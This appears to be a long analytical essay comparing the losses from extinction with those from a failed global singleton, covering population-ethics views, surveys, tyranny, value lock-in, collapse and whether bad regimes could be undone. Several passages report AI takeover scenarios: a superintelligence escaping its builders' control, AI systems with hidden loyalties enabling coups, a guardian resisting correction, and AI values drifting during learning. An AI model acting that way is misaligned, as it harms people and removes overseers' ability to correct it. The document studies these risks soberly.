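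### Lives that nobody will live

On other views, nobody is worse off for never having been born, so nothing is lost if future generations never exist. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) describes a similar view, on which extinction is bad primarily because it would kill everyone alive. On that view, a catastrophe that killed nearly everyone would be almost as bad as extinction.

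If future people don't count at all, permanent dystopia is a smaller concern, since most of its victims are not yet born. But it seems absurd to ignore the torture of a child because the child will be born next century. Most philosophers drawn to these views therefore accept an asymmetry, on which creating a miserable person does harm even though creating a happy one does no good.

With the asymmetry, the loss from a dystopia grows with every generation. Extinction deprives the present generation of the rest of their lives, a loss set here at 1. If people under a tyranny had lives slightly worse than nothing, at −0.1 each, every later generation of the same size would add 0.1 to the loss, and ten generations would add as much as extinction. No amount of later happiness could offset this, because later happy lives don't count in an outcome's favour. So a view that makes extinction less important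 can make a permanent dystopia much worse in comparison.

### Survival as a chance to recover

Some people would choose nearly any dystopia over extinction because the survivors might one day do better. If there is a probability r that a dystopia ends and a good future follows, its expected loss is roughly (1 − r) × L, where L is the loss if it never ends. It is better than extinction if

r > 1 − 1/L

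The chance of recovery must be above one in three for a dystopia with a loss of 1.5, above one in two for a loss of 2, and above 91 percent for a loss of 11. The calculation ignores suffering before the recovery, so the true thresholds are somewhat higher.

The argument is about facts more than values. If a dystopia is permanent, r is zero and survival offers no such advantage, so anyone who makes the argument is claiming that the dystopia might not be permanent. Under a singleton, the people running a dystopia have the most power to end it, which is a reason to assume a low r. Someone could also value the survival of humanity and its culture for its own sake, but would then have to say how much misery that survival is worth.

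*Beyond Existential Risk* discusses an extreme view on which only the end of civilization has permanent effects. On this view, even a global dictatorship hardly matters in the long run, and the only aim should be to keep civilization going. The paper considers lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction, so it rejects this view.

### What surveys have found

Schubert and colleagues tested a version of Parfit's thought experiment on the public. They asked people to rank no catastrophe, a catastrophe killing 80 percent of humanity and a catastrophe killing everyone. They then asked those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, whether the difference was greater between the first two outcomes or the last two. Only 23 percent of the British sample and 19 percent of an American sample chose the last two, meaning that they found extinction uniquely bad.

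These answers changed considerably with the description. The British figure rose to 50 percent when the researchers reminded people that survivors could go on to a long future, and to 77 percent when they said that this future would be better than today in every conceivable way. The American figures rose to 39 and 67 percent, respectively. Among Oxford students, the figure was 37 percent in a control group and 77 percent in a utopia group.

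People thus seem to agree that the loss from extinction depends on how good the future would otherwise have been. They are less sure that creating happy people makes the world better. On that question, participants in a separate American study gave an average answer of 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to neutral. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* surveyed 2,147 people in the United States and China. The median American put the risk of extinction this century at 5 percent, but thought it would have to be about 30 percent before preventing extinction should be society's highest priority.

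We can't tell from either result whether people think a dystopia would be worse than extinction. Schubert and colleagues described a utopian future to some participants but never a dystopian one. If a better future makes extinction seem worse, a terrible future should make it seem less bad, but we don't know how many people would prefer extinction to permanent tyranny or mass suffering.

### The loss under each view

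The table uses the happiness and suffering figures from the five worlds above. The recovery row adds a 20 percent chance that each surviving world eventually becomes good.

| View | Extinction | Comfortable stagnation | Harsh totalitarianism | Mass suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxipok, for comparison | 1: not an OK outcome | 1: Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe | 1: not an OK outcome | 1: not an OK outcome, and the rule has no lower grade |
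| Totalling, good future on Earth | 1: all future happiness is lost | 0.3: most lives are happy, but less so than they could be | About 1: happiness and suffering balance, and a small change tips it either way | 2: as much suffering as the good future had happiness |
| Totalling, good future across space | 1: all future happiness is lost | Just under 1: one planet's happiness is a tiny share of what was possible | About 1: one planet's balance hardly counts, whatever it is | Just over 1 on Earth; 2 if it spreads as far as the good future would have |
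| Suffering counts ten times | 1: a future almost free of suffering is lost; the scale fails if that future has much suffering | 1.2: the remaining suffering outweighs the happiness | 4.6: the suffering far outweighs the happiness | 11: there is only suffering, at ten times the weight |
| Lives not created are no loss, but miserable lives are bad | 1: everyone alive loses the rest of their life | At most 0.3: later generations would have had most of the missing progress, and their loss doesn't count | About 1: living people lose the value of their lives; later generations add more if their lives are worse than nothing | 2 for the present generation, plus 1 for each later one |
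| Survival keeps a 20 percent chance of recovery (totalling, on Earth) | 1: nobody is left to recover | 0.24: four-fifths of 0.3 | 0.8: four-fifths of 1, so better than extinction | 1.6: four-fifths of 2, and recovery would need a chance above one in two to make it better than extinction |

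## The ways a protective singleton can fail and what each would cost

A protective singleton could end in mass suffering or in a comfortable world that never improves. In the five-world example, mass suffering has a loss of 2 and comfortable stagnation has a loss of 0.3. We cannot put a single figure on the loss from a failed singleton without knowing which failures to expect.

A singleton's power reaches everywhere, so its failures usually affect everyone. A failure can still be partial if it leaves people much of what makes life good, or if it eventually ends. A total failure destroys nearly all the value of a good future, so its loss is close to 1 or higher. A partial failure leaves a substantial share of that value.

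*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* separates four parts of a catastrophe that need explaining: the failure that starts it, its spread, the breakdown of a protective barrier, and the loss of realistic ways to recover. When a singleton fails, the failure starts at the centre and does not have to spread far, and the agency that failed was the main barrier against catastrophe. The harm therefore depends mostly on what the agency does with its power and on whether people can recover afterwards.

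The table gives rough judgements, using the totalling view and a good future on Earth except where it mentions space.

| Failure | Likely loss | Total or partial |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong values from the start | About 1, or more if the guardian's goals produce suffering | Total |
| Capture by a person or clique | 0.3 under a mild autocrat, about 1 under a harsh one, far more under a sadist | Usually total |
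| Values that are nearly right | Anything from almost 0 to far above 1 | Either |
| One mistaken decision | 0.02 if people recover, 1 if everyone dies | Usually partial |
| Decent values frozen too early | 0.3 or less, unless those values permit mass suffering | Usually partial |
| Too much protection | About 0.3, or just under 1 if a good future would have spread through space | Partial on Earth |
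| Collapse | Between 0.02 and 1 | Usually partial |

### Wrong values from the start

People might build a guardian and discover too late that it has other goals. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe how an arms race could lead to this. A state with a decisive lead in superintelligence could put itself at the head of a world hierarchy. But states in a race tend to neglect safety, and a superintelligence that escaped their control "might itself become the hierarch", a singleton that none of them wanted.

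*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) describes the two outcomes that earlier writers mostly expected. An AI might kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing some other goal. Or there might be a "value extinction", in which some form of humanity survives but an AI runs the future according to values that everyone alive today would consider worthless. Neither future has any value, so each has a loss of 1.

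The loss is close to 1 because an indifferent machine has no particular reason to keep anyone alive, whether happy or miserable. It would be higher if the machine's goal produced suffering as a by-product. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* calls such risks "incidental" and distinguishes them from "agential" risks, in which someone inflicts the harm on purpose. Factory farming causes incidental suffering today, because farmers want cheap meat and the way it is produced makes the animals suffer. A machine that used vast numbers of sentient programs in its calculations could cause incidental suffering on a far larger scale.

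Human founders can have the wrong values too. A world government founded on a doctrine of racial supremacy would be a failure from the start, and the loss would depend on how many people it oppressed and how badly.

### Capture by a person or clique

A singleton may also start well and then be taken over by people who want its power for themselves. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar studied how AI could make this easier in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Seizing a state has always required the cooperation of many people, and a coup can fail if soldiers or officials refuse to take part. AI systems that could do their jobs would make their cooperation unnecessary. A head of state might openly deploy systems that obeyed him instead of the law. Developers might build in secret loyalties that are hard to detect. Or a few people might have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone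 else's at strategy, weapons design or hacking.

The same systems would help the new ruler stay in power. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that leaders with automated armies and bureaucracies could rely on a much smaller coalition of supporters. According to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a totalitarian government would no longer have to enlist millions of citizens as functionaries.

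A protective singleton would be especially useful to a usurper, because the wide surveillance and overwhelming force it needs to prevent catastrophes would already be in place. The usurper could also cite its protective purpose as an excuse for using these powers. The *Overview* warns that the reaction to bioterrorism and uncontrolled AI could become an "overcorrection" that leads to an entrenched totalitarian regime.

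How bad capture would be depends on who captures the singleton. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, are most worried about people with strong "Dark Tetrad" traits: Machiavellianism (manipulating others in pursuit of power), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. They argue that such people often reach high office and that the most dangerous are hard to identify. Psychologists mostly diagnose people who have committed crimes or whose problems force them to seek help. A clever candidate with good self-control fits neither group and can lie on a questionnaire.

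Their worst case is someone like Hitler or Stalin who has an obedient superintelligence and can live forever as a computer copy of his mind, with nobody left to restrain his sadism. They count this as both an existential risk and a suffering risk (s-risk), a risk of suffering that vastly exceeds all suffering on Earth so far.

The evidence that personality makes so much difference is limited, as Althaus and Baumann admit. Hitler, Stalin and Mao were directly involved in several of history's greatest atrocities, but political instability or extremist ideology may explain more than their personalities do. Historians may also look harder for cruelty in leaders who did great harm. Some rulers of fairly autocratic states, such as Marcus Aurelius and Lee Kuan Yew, governed comparatively well. If someone like them captured the singleton, the result might be closer to comfortable stagnation than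 to tyranny.

Even so, the worst captors greatly affect the average loss. Suppose 70 percent of captors would be harsh tyrants who cause a loss of 1, 25 percent would be mild autocrats who cause a loss of 0.3, and 5 percent would be sadists who create enough suffering beings to cause a loss of 10. The average loss from capture would be 0.7 + 0.075 + 0.5 = 1.275. The sadists would account for almost 40 percent of it, and without them capture would on average be less bad than extinction.

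An ordinary dictator also has trouble finding a reliable successor. Caplan (2005) suggests in an Econlib post that this is partly because free countries expose possible successors to "demoralizing outside influences", which a captured world government would not face.

### Values that are nearly right

An essay on the website Reducing Suffering argues that the loss doesn't always shrink as a guardian's values get closer to ours. People who try to align a superintelligence, that is, to give it human values, might get those values almost right, and some of these "near misses" could cause astronomical amounts of suffering.

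A machine that values human life will keep people alive and perhaps create many more, so any error in its idea of a good life could affect all of them. For example, if it valued survival but gave no weight to pain, it might keep them alive in agony forever. A machine whose only goal is to make paper clips has little reason to keep or create minds like ours. Expected suffering could therefore rise before it fell as people got better at alignment.

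OpenAI reported a small real case of this kind in 2019. Its researchers were training a language model on human ratings when a programming bug reversed the sign of the reward. The model still wrote fluent English, but it learned to produce sexually explicit text, which the raters had instructions to mark very low. Random garbage would have been less harmful. The researchers were asleep and noticed the problem only after training had finished. They could discard the model, which would not be possible with a singleton that resisted correction.

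Near misses vary enormously in cost. Sotala and Gloor use a simple calculus in which a happy life counts as +1, a miserable life as −1 and nonexistence as 0. Suppose the future is as large as a good one would have been, but a fraction f of the people in it are miserable. Its value is then (1 − f) − f, or 1 − 2f, which gives

Loss = 2f

If suffering and happiness count equally, the future is worse than extinction when more than half of all lives are miserable. If suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, the loss is 11f times the loss from extinction, where f is the fraction of lives that are miserable, and the threshold falls to one life in eleven.

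Sotala and Gloor distinguish three outcomes that fit this calculation well. In an *astronomical suffering outcome*, only a fraction of the population suffers terribly, but the population is so large that their suffering exceeds all the suffering in Earth's history. In a *net suffering outcome*, miserable lives outnumber happy ones at some point. In a *pan-generational net suffering outcome*, miserable lives outnumber happy ones across all of time. By the simple calculation, only this last one is worse than extinction.

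A single star could support an estimated 10²⁵ minds. If one in a million were in agony, there would be 10¹⁹ miserable minds, more than a billion times the number of people now alive. The loss would still be only 0.000002 if everyone else was happy. Many people will find this figure absurdly low, particularly those who think that no amount of happiness can make up for torture. They might consider this future worse than no future at all.

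Sotala and Gloor compare civilizations with individuals to show that a loss above 1 is possible. In one survey, a majority of seriously ill hospital patients judged some conditions, such as depending on a feeding tube, to be worse than death. Sotala and Gloor acknowledge that the patients were mostly judging conditions they had not experienced. The analogy supports the idea that a world could be worse than extinction, but it provides no estimate of how likely a near miss would be to produce such a world.

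A singleton with good values could also prevent astronomical suffering by stopping others from creating miserable minds. Sotala and Gloor argue that superintelligence might either cause such suffering or prevent it. Anyone who counts near misses against the singleton should also count the suffering it would prevent.

### One mistaken decision

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *World Government Risks Collective Suicide* that a central power will eventually destroy itself. He compares it to a person whose mood changes every month and who dies if it ever turns suicidal. To live 83 years, this person needs about a thousand safe months in a row. A world government needs similar luck for much longer. With a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, it would have a 90 percent chance of surviving for a thousand years, but less than a 0.01 percent chance of surviving for a hundred thousand.

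Hanson includes disasters that a government causes through foolish or broken thinking as well as those it intends. He writes that when one power destroys itself in a sufficiently decentralized world, others take its place and resources, so the sane powers survive, but no one would replace a world government that destroyed itself. He tentatively guesses that this is the largest "filter" ahead of us, the largest obstacle to a civilization's long-term survival.

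The argument assumes that public moods change quickly and more or less at random. One reader of the post replied that institutions exist partly to prevent this, since a new mood has to last about four years to win a majority in Congress. The reader also doubted that public opinion suddenly jumps to extremes. These points lower the yearly risk, but the risk would have to keep falling for a government to last indefinitely.

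A more serious reply is that a world authority prevents the kind of war most likely to kill everyone. Jebari and Adler (2025) argue in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* that only a war between great powers would be likely to involve enough nuclear weapons to threaten extinction. Rivalry between great powers is dangerous even in peacetime. The Soviet Union built a biological weapons programme that could produce up to 90 tons of weaponized smallpox, and in 1979 it accidentally released anthrax spores. A world system of governance would reduce both the danger of war and the pressure to build such weapons.

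Hanson's replacement mechanism also works only if the other powers survive when one destroys itself. If two rival powers each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruining civilization in a given year, the combined risk would be about 2 in 10,000. A single authority with the same chance would pose half that risk, and wars between the rivals would widen the gap. Hanson's argument therefore favours a world in which no power can destroy the others along with itself, and that is not true today.

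Jebari and Adler don't show that preventing war requires a singleton, though. Their "world system of governance" could be anything from a voluntary union of states to a centralized world state. In a version by the political scientist Daniel Deudney, several separate authorities would have to agree before anyone could use weapons of mass destruction. Hanson says that people survive suicidal moods partly because their minds are divided, and Deudney's system would divide a government in a similar way.

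A decision that killed everyone would have a loss of 1, but most mistakes would be far less serious. For example, a badly planned project to cool the climate might ruin harvests everywhere, but if people stopped it and recovered, the loss would be about 0.02, as for other recoverable disasters. Somin argues in an essay for the Cato Institute that voters would know even less about a world government's policies than about a national government's, so mistakes might be frequent. Frequent recoverable mistakes would still add up to a smaller loss than one fatal mistake.

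### Decent values frozen too early

A guardian might have the best values of its time and preserve them after people would otherwise have learned better. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) calls this "value lock-in", where powerful AI with particular values may determine the values of the future. The *Overview* warns that AI could perpetuate the flaws in today's values and prevent further moral progress.

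Someone who had given the world a permanent constitution in 1700 might have sincerely wanted to protect everyone and still permitted slavery. We can't easily name the equivalent errors in our own values, because we would correct them if we could see them. Our treatment of animals may be one, and our treatment of digital minds may become another.

An ideology's timing matters more than how long it would last on its own. In an interview that Althaus and Baumann quote, MacAskill notes that it only has to survive until some "eternal lock-in event". A doctrine that would have gone out of fashion in thirty years could last forever if its supporters controlled the guardian in year twenty-nine.

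Losing moral progress need not be worse than extinction, which counts as a loss of 1. If the frozen values let nine-tenths of all sentient beings live happily but neglected the remaining tenth, whose lives were miserable, the loss would be 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. The loss could exceed 1 if the neglected beings were a majority, as digital minds might one day be, or if suffering counted ten times as much as happiness, since 11 × 0.1 = 1.1. A loss that large would come from the suffering that the values permitted, because freezing values while everyone was reasonably happy couldn't cause it.

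The estimate also assumes that values would otherwise have improved. If they were as likely to get worse as to get better by the same amount, freezing them would do no harm on average, and it would rule out both the worst and the best outcomes.

### Too much protection

A protective singleton could also fail by being too cautious. People blame agencies for disasters they allow but rarely for inventions they prevent, so a singleton might ban one risky technology after another until progress stopped. *Our society lacks good self-preservation mechanisms* lists a "misguided world government" that stops technological progress as an existential risk, separate from a repressive global regime.

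A guardian that wants to remain supreme has a reason to prevent space settlement, because Bostrom's definition implies that a government on Earth stops being a singleton if colonies can challenge it. Hanson has long feared that a world government might decide to prevent the colonization of the universe, and in *Beware Competent World Govt* he lists this among his worries, along with rot and collective suicide.

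As long as people's lives are on the whole worth living, a ban on growth can't be worse than extinction in the totalling calculation, because any world with a positive value has a loss below 1. But a ban could leave humanity unable to deal with an asteroid or another natural danger. If comfortable stagnation lasted only a tenth as long as the good future would, its value would fall from 0.7 to 0.07 and its loss would rise from 0.3 to 0.93.

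People with different moral views disagree sharply about how bad a ban on space colonization would be. Sotala and Gloor note that classical utilitarians may consider an uncolonized universe an enormous waste of potential happiness. People who see no loss in happy lives that never begin may think the ban does very little harm, and they may even welcome the ban if they expect settlers to spread suffering.

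### Collapse

A singleton could fail by breaking up, and its former subjects might then be less able to look after themselves than if they had never had a protector. They might have disbanded their armies, dropped their alliances and left disease control to the singleton. Even competent provincial governments might have no experience of negotiating with an armed neighbour.

Some of the singleton's benefits would create this danger. Global military spending was 2.4 trillion dollars in 2023, and Jebari and Adler say one advantage of world governance is that part of this money could go to preventing other disasters. That would help while the peace lasted, but after a collapse, whoever rearmed first might be able to conquer everyone else.

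People may also have lost skills. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* describes "enfeeblement", in which organizations hand control to AI systems to keep up as the world accelerates, and people have few incentives to learn anything. Enfeeblement could therefore happen in a decentralized world too, but a singleton would make it worse if everyone depended on the same system and it stopped working.

How bad a singleton's collapse would be depends on the chance that no recovery follows, as with disasters in a decentralized world. With the losses from the worked example, the average loss is about 0.22 if one collapse in five is unrecoverable. A collapse that killed everyone would have a loss of 1, the same as extinction from any other cause. The loss could exceed 1 only if something worse than extinction followed, such as permanent rule by a sadistic conqueror. If the singleton had already become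 a tyranny, its collapse might be the best thing that could happen.

### Would a competent guardian avoid these failures?

A government that made ruinous mistakes or let its institutions decay would probably not last. One could therefore argue that any guardian capable of lasting could also avoid most of these failures, because it would foresee the effects of its decisions, resist coups and keep reserves in case it fell.

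This is a good reply to some of them, since competence reduces the chance of accidental ruin, collapse and capture from outside. But competence doesn't make the guardian's goals good, and a competent guardian with the wrong values will carry them out more effectively. If insiders capture the guardian, they gain its competence along with its power.

Hanson reached a similar conclusion in *Beware Competent World Govt*, where he writes that he had missed "the most worrisome scenario", a competent world government with bad values. He thinks existing forms of government become less competent or accountable as they grow, so a world government built on them probably wouldn't last long. A better form of government could change that, such as his own proposal, "futarchy", in which people choose goals as measurable outcomes and betting markets identify the policies most likely to achieve them.

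In Hanson's surprisingly mild example, the government's goal is to preserve itself for as long as possible while pleasing its residents. It might be very good at preventing rivals from emerging, while gradual cultural change shrank the population "comfortably toward extinction". Nobody would have to suffer much. The loss would approach 1 if extinction came soon, but would not exceed it. The example therefore shows that a competent government could cause a total failure, but does not show that this failure would be worse than extinction.

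Competence can raise a singleton's expected loss even when it makes failure rarer. Suppose a clumsy singleton has a 10 percent chance of collapsing and a separate 4 percent chance of having bad values, in which case it falls apart before doing permanent damage. If either failure has a loss of 0.2, the expected loss is 0.14 × 0.2 = 0.028. A competent singleton never collapses and has the same 4 percent chance of bad values, but those values last and the loss is 1. Its expected loss is 0.04, which is higher even though it fails less than a third as often. With these invented figures, the competent singleton is the better choice only if its chance of bad values is below 2.8 percent.

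A guardian might lower that chance by looking for errors in its own values and letting people correct them. But it would need to want correction, and no amount of competence guarantees that. Hanson thinks a competent government covering a large region might be what "we need to get us to the stars" if it pursued a long-term goal inconsistent with civilizational collapse.

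## Judging whether a failed singleton could ever be undone

A guardian with bad values might never want to be corrected. Its subjects would then have to overthrow it or wait for it to decay. Their chances of success matter a lot to the comparison, because in the worked example the singleton becomes the lesser risk once people can undo more than about 70 percent of its failures. No singleton has existed, so the evidence has to come from ordinary states and from arguments about what technology will allow.

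### Four ways to lose power

In *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, Orwell lists four ways a ruling group can fall: outsiders conquer it, it governs so inefficiently that the masses revolt, it allows a strong and discontented middle group to form, or it loses its self-confidence and willingness to govern. A ruling class that could guard against all four would rule forever, and its own state of mind matters most in the end.

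Caplan compares this list with the fate of the twentieth century's totalitarian regimes. He finds that revolt from below mattered little. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao starved millions, and conditions were comparatively good by the time the reforms began. Foreign armies removed the Nazis from power. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home, and Caplan sees every reason to think he would have stayed dictator for life if he had followed the less aggressive foreign policy his generals wanted.

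Stalin and Mao ruled for life, and their regimes softened only when others took over. Khrushchev kept the basic Soviet system but killed far fewer people, released most of the slave labourers and allowed some criticism of Stalin. This demoralized loyal party members, who now heard from their own leaders that Stalin had been a tyrant. The colleagues who removed Khrushchev stopped this criticism, but as they aged they had trouble finding reliable veterans of the Stalin years to lead the country. In 1985 the party chose the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev. His moderate reforms escalated, and the Soviet Union broke up six years later. China changed faster. Soon after Mao died in 1976, Deng Xiaoping came to power and began moving towards a market economy, though the country remained a dictatorship.

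Caplan concludes that these regimes could have lasted much longer if their leaders had tried harder. The Politburo could have considered only hardliners, and Mao could have killed every suspected reformer, Deng included. He admits that the evidence is thin, since the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc basically counts as one observation.

*Singleton*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same history. It argues that despotic regimes have often improved from inside, so societies may not tend to settle into dictatorship, though it calls this a very informal picture. Caplan is probably right that stricter selection would have kept hardliners in charge, but neither the Soviet Union nor China managed it, perhaps because leaders could not tell what their colleagues believed. North Korea has been more successful at this. As 80,000 Hours notes, the Kim dynasty has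 survived for more than three-quarters of a century and has twice passed power from father to son.

Technology could make the selection easier. Caplan doubts that better surveillance would add much, because the population was already afraid to resist. He worries more about brain scans that could expose secret sceptics inside the ruling party.

### A regime with no neighbours

According to Caplan, the successors lost faith mainly because they could see other countries. People in freer societies were obviously richer and happier, and high officials were the most likely to travel and notice. A totalitarian regime can shield its future leaders from foreign influence by cutting off contact, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but then it can't borrow ideas. Eventually it falls so far behind that outsiders could remove it at little risk to themselves.

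With all five outside corrections gone, a world regime's officials would have no direct evidence that a better life was possible, and the regime could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Stagnation might even help it survive, because "avoid all change" is an easier rule to apply than "avoid all change that could endanger the regime".

This explanation fits Gorbachev better than Khrushchev. Officials who had lived through Stalin's purges had their own reasons to want them to stop, whatever life was like in the West. The second generation of leaders in a world tyranny would have the same reasons. They might end the worst terror while keeping the population unfree, which would be a real improvement but not a recovery.

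Isolated societies are the closest thing to a test of whether a failed singleton could be undone. *Singleton* suggests Tokugawa Japan, some periods of Chinese history and the heartland of the Roman Empire, but concedes that none fits well. Japan's isolation does support Caplan on one point, because the country almost completely suppressed the use of guns for a long time and its government rearmed only after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

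Caplan also gives a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. He puts the chance at 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries doesn't fall during that time, and at 25 percent if it falls to one. He calls these figures guesses. They imply at most a one in five chance that the number of countries falls to one, since otherwise his overall figure would be above 5 percent. They also imply that a world totalitarian regime, once established, would have at least a 25 percent chance of lasting a thousand years, because the 25 percent covers both its rise and its survival.

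80,000 Hours gives a much lower estimate, about 0.3 percent over roughly the next century. It multiplies a 25 percent chance that technology makes permanent rule possible, a 25 percent chance that someone tries to use it that way, and a 5 percent chance that they succeed. The last factor is low partly because the rest of the world would resist. A singleton that had already gone bad would face no outside resistance, so the factor would have to be higher. Raising it to 50 percent brings the estimate to about 3 percent.

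### Storing a goal and carrying it out

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make the fullest case for permanence. They assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, which is a weaker assumption than superintelligence. They argue that people could use such AI to build an institution that would pursue almost any chosen goal for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

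The institution would first have to preserve its goal. A written constitution is a poor way to do this, because nobody can ask its authors about situations they did not foresee. An AI system could spend years learning from the founders how they would decide difficult cases, and the institution could store that system and consult it about new cases. It might also store emulations of the founders, which are software copies of their minds.

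Digital data is easy to protect against random damage. Suppose each copy of a bit has an independent 1 percent chance of being corrupted before the next check, when the system restores whichever value most of the copies have. The chance of an error is 1 in 100 with one copy, about 1 in 3,400 with three and about 1 in 100,000 with five. If the copies are in different parts of the world, only a global catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

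The institution also needs servants who carry out the goal faithfully. States have always had to rely on people, who have desires of their own. Nobody yet knows how to align advanced AI reliably, but Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution would face an easier version of the problem. Its AI would not need to be superhuman, and the institution could ban rival systems, so its own could be slow and expensive to check. Its founders might also accept a system that shared their values only roughly, since the alternative would be handing power to generations of people who shared them less.

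A more serious difficulty is that an AI system that acts in the world has to learn about it, and learning might change what the system values. Error correction catches only mistakes in storing and running a program, so it would not prevent this change, which could occur while the program ran perfectly.

Finnveden and colleagues propose several defences. The institution could keep resetting its systems to a state it had already tested. For an important decision, it could start many fresh copies of the original system, give each the arguments in a different order and see whether they agreed. It could also have supervisors check the systems' work without studying the problem as closely themselves. If an argument still kept changing the systems' values, the institution could forbid them to consider it. In the extreme case, it could stop all philosophical and technological progress so that no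 unfamiliar situation ever arose.

### Old age, revolt and foreign enemies

AI systems need not die, so an institution run by them would have no succession problem. It is uncertain how much longer this would make a regime last. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. This is a useful check on Caplan's argument, but the average dictator is not much like Stalin or Mao, who had no serious rivals and lost power only by dying.

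Revolts often succeed because soldiers or police join them or stand aside, and aligned machines would do neither. A dominant institution could also watch everybody. In 2022, renting hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about 10 dollars an hour. Assigning one such machine to every person on Earth around the clock would have cost about 700 trillion dollars a year, several times world economic output. However, the price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 each decade. Finnveden and colleagues also doubt that the institution would need to watch so closely. It would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, assembling a rival power or leaving for parts of space it did not control.

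A world government has no foreign enemies on Earth, and natural disasters would seldom threaten it. Ord estimated the existential risk from natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 per century. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten humanity mainly by throwing up dust that blocks the sun and ruins harvests, but machines running on nuclear power would not need them.

### What the argument assumes

Finnveden and colleagues claim such an institution is feasible, but say little about whether anyone would build one. Perhaps almost nobody would want an institution they could not alter if they changed their minds. Finnveden and colleagues also think stability can be good, since a stable institution could protect human rights for a million years.

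They are most confident about storing goals and fending off attackers, and less confident about alignment and drift. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they also have no argument that rules out every source of drift. They are especially confident that a civilization could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, since it could give up all progress to do so. Leaving aside encounters with aliens, they think it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years.

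The argument starts with an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance, can make as many loyal AI systems as it likes and is determined to keep power. Not every failed singleton would meet these conditions. A clique that captured an AI-run guardian would inherit the machinery it needed, but a world government that turned tyrannical while it still depended on human soldiers and officials would lack that machinery and still face three of Orwell's four dangers. An AI guardian that had the wrong values from the start would be the result of its builders' failure at alignment. Finnveden and colleagues don't discuss whether such an AI could build a stable order of its own, but they expect failed alignment to leave misaligned AI in charge rather than return control to humans.

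### Rulers and subjects who cannot change their minds

William MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) describes another way a regime could last. Most beings in a future society may be artificial, and their designers will be able to choose their preferences. A dictator could therefore fill the world with subjects who sincerely supported him, and he would not need secret police if he knew that nobody would ever rebel.

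The rulers could also change themselves. MacAskill imagines a religious zealot who alters himself so that no evidence could ever weaken his faith. A whole ruling class could do the same, which would remove the danger Orwell considered decisive. MacAskill suggests another route to the same result when he asks what would have happened if Stalin could have copied his mind in the 1950s and put a copy in every important post.

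MacAskill is careful about the word "lock-in" because it suggests that nobody has the power to change anything. In many of the cases he worries about, the rulers could end the regime at any time but never do. A world dictator might think hard about his values and give up power, but nobody could pressure him to do so.

A regime does not need all this technology on its first day. A world government that is fairly sure of staying in power for 10 years could use that time to secure the next 20, and those 20 to secure the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The last chance to remove a regime could therefore come long before the regime is permanent.

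### Rot

Robin Hanson raises the opposite possibility in *Will World Government Rot?*. He notes that some systems improve with time while others decay, and asks which kind a world government would be. Large computer programs decay because, as programmers add features and adapt the code to new hardware, parts that used to be separate come to depend on each other. Each further change takes more work, until somebody throws the program away and writes a new one. Legal codes also become more tangled. The emperor Justinian had Roman law simplified, which helped, but such reforms are rare. Old firms grow more slowly than young ones, and empires rise and fall.

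Ecosystems and industries with many competing firms keep producing new things even though the organisms and firms in them die. Hanson suspects that global governance is closer to a single firm than to an industry, but he leaves the question open and asks whether a simple, modular system might escape the problem.

Some quantitative evidence supports him. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) applies survival analysis, a method for studying death in organisms and breakdowns in machines, to premodern states. The study covered 324 states over five thousand years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*. The risk that a state would end rose steeply for about its first two centuries and then levelled off. Scheffer and colleagues suggest that environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and institutions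 that enrich a few people at everyone else's expense may gradually make states less resilient, until a drought or an invasion ends a state that would have survived the same shock when it was young.

These mechanisms don't obviously depend on neighbouring states, so they could weaken a world government too. A regime run for a small clique would be especially prone to the last two. But some states in the study lasted for millennia, and the risk stopped rising after two centuries. The University of Exeter adds that some societies survived crises and lasted much longer by reinventing themselves. That is encouraging if reinvention means reform, but a tyranny might also reinvent itself by replacing its officials with machines.

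Decay may not end an institution that has no competitor to replace it. Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, found that publicly traded American firms die at about the same rate whatever their age, and that half are gone after roughly ten years. Most of these deaths are mergers and acquisitions, which require another firm. Old software likewise disappears because somebody has written a replacement, and many premodern states fell to conquerors. A rotten singleton would have no competitor, so it might become poorer and more incompetent for centuries without collapsing.

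### Do immortal rulers keep their values?

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), Hanson objects that immortality doesn't make values stable. Cities, clubs and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. People change their values within one lifetime. Software doesn't age biologically, but it rots and programmers keep altering it. He also doubts that an AI's values would be stored in a separate module that learning could not change.

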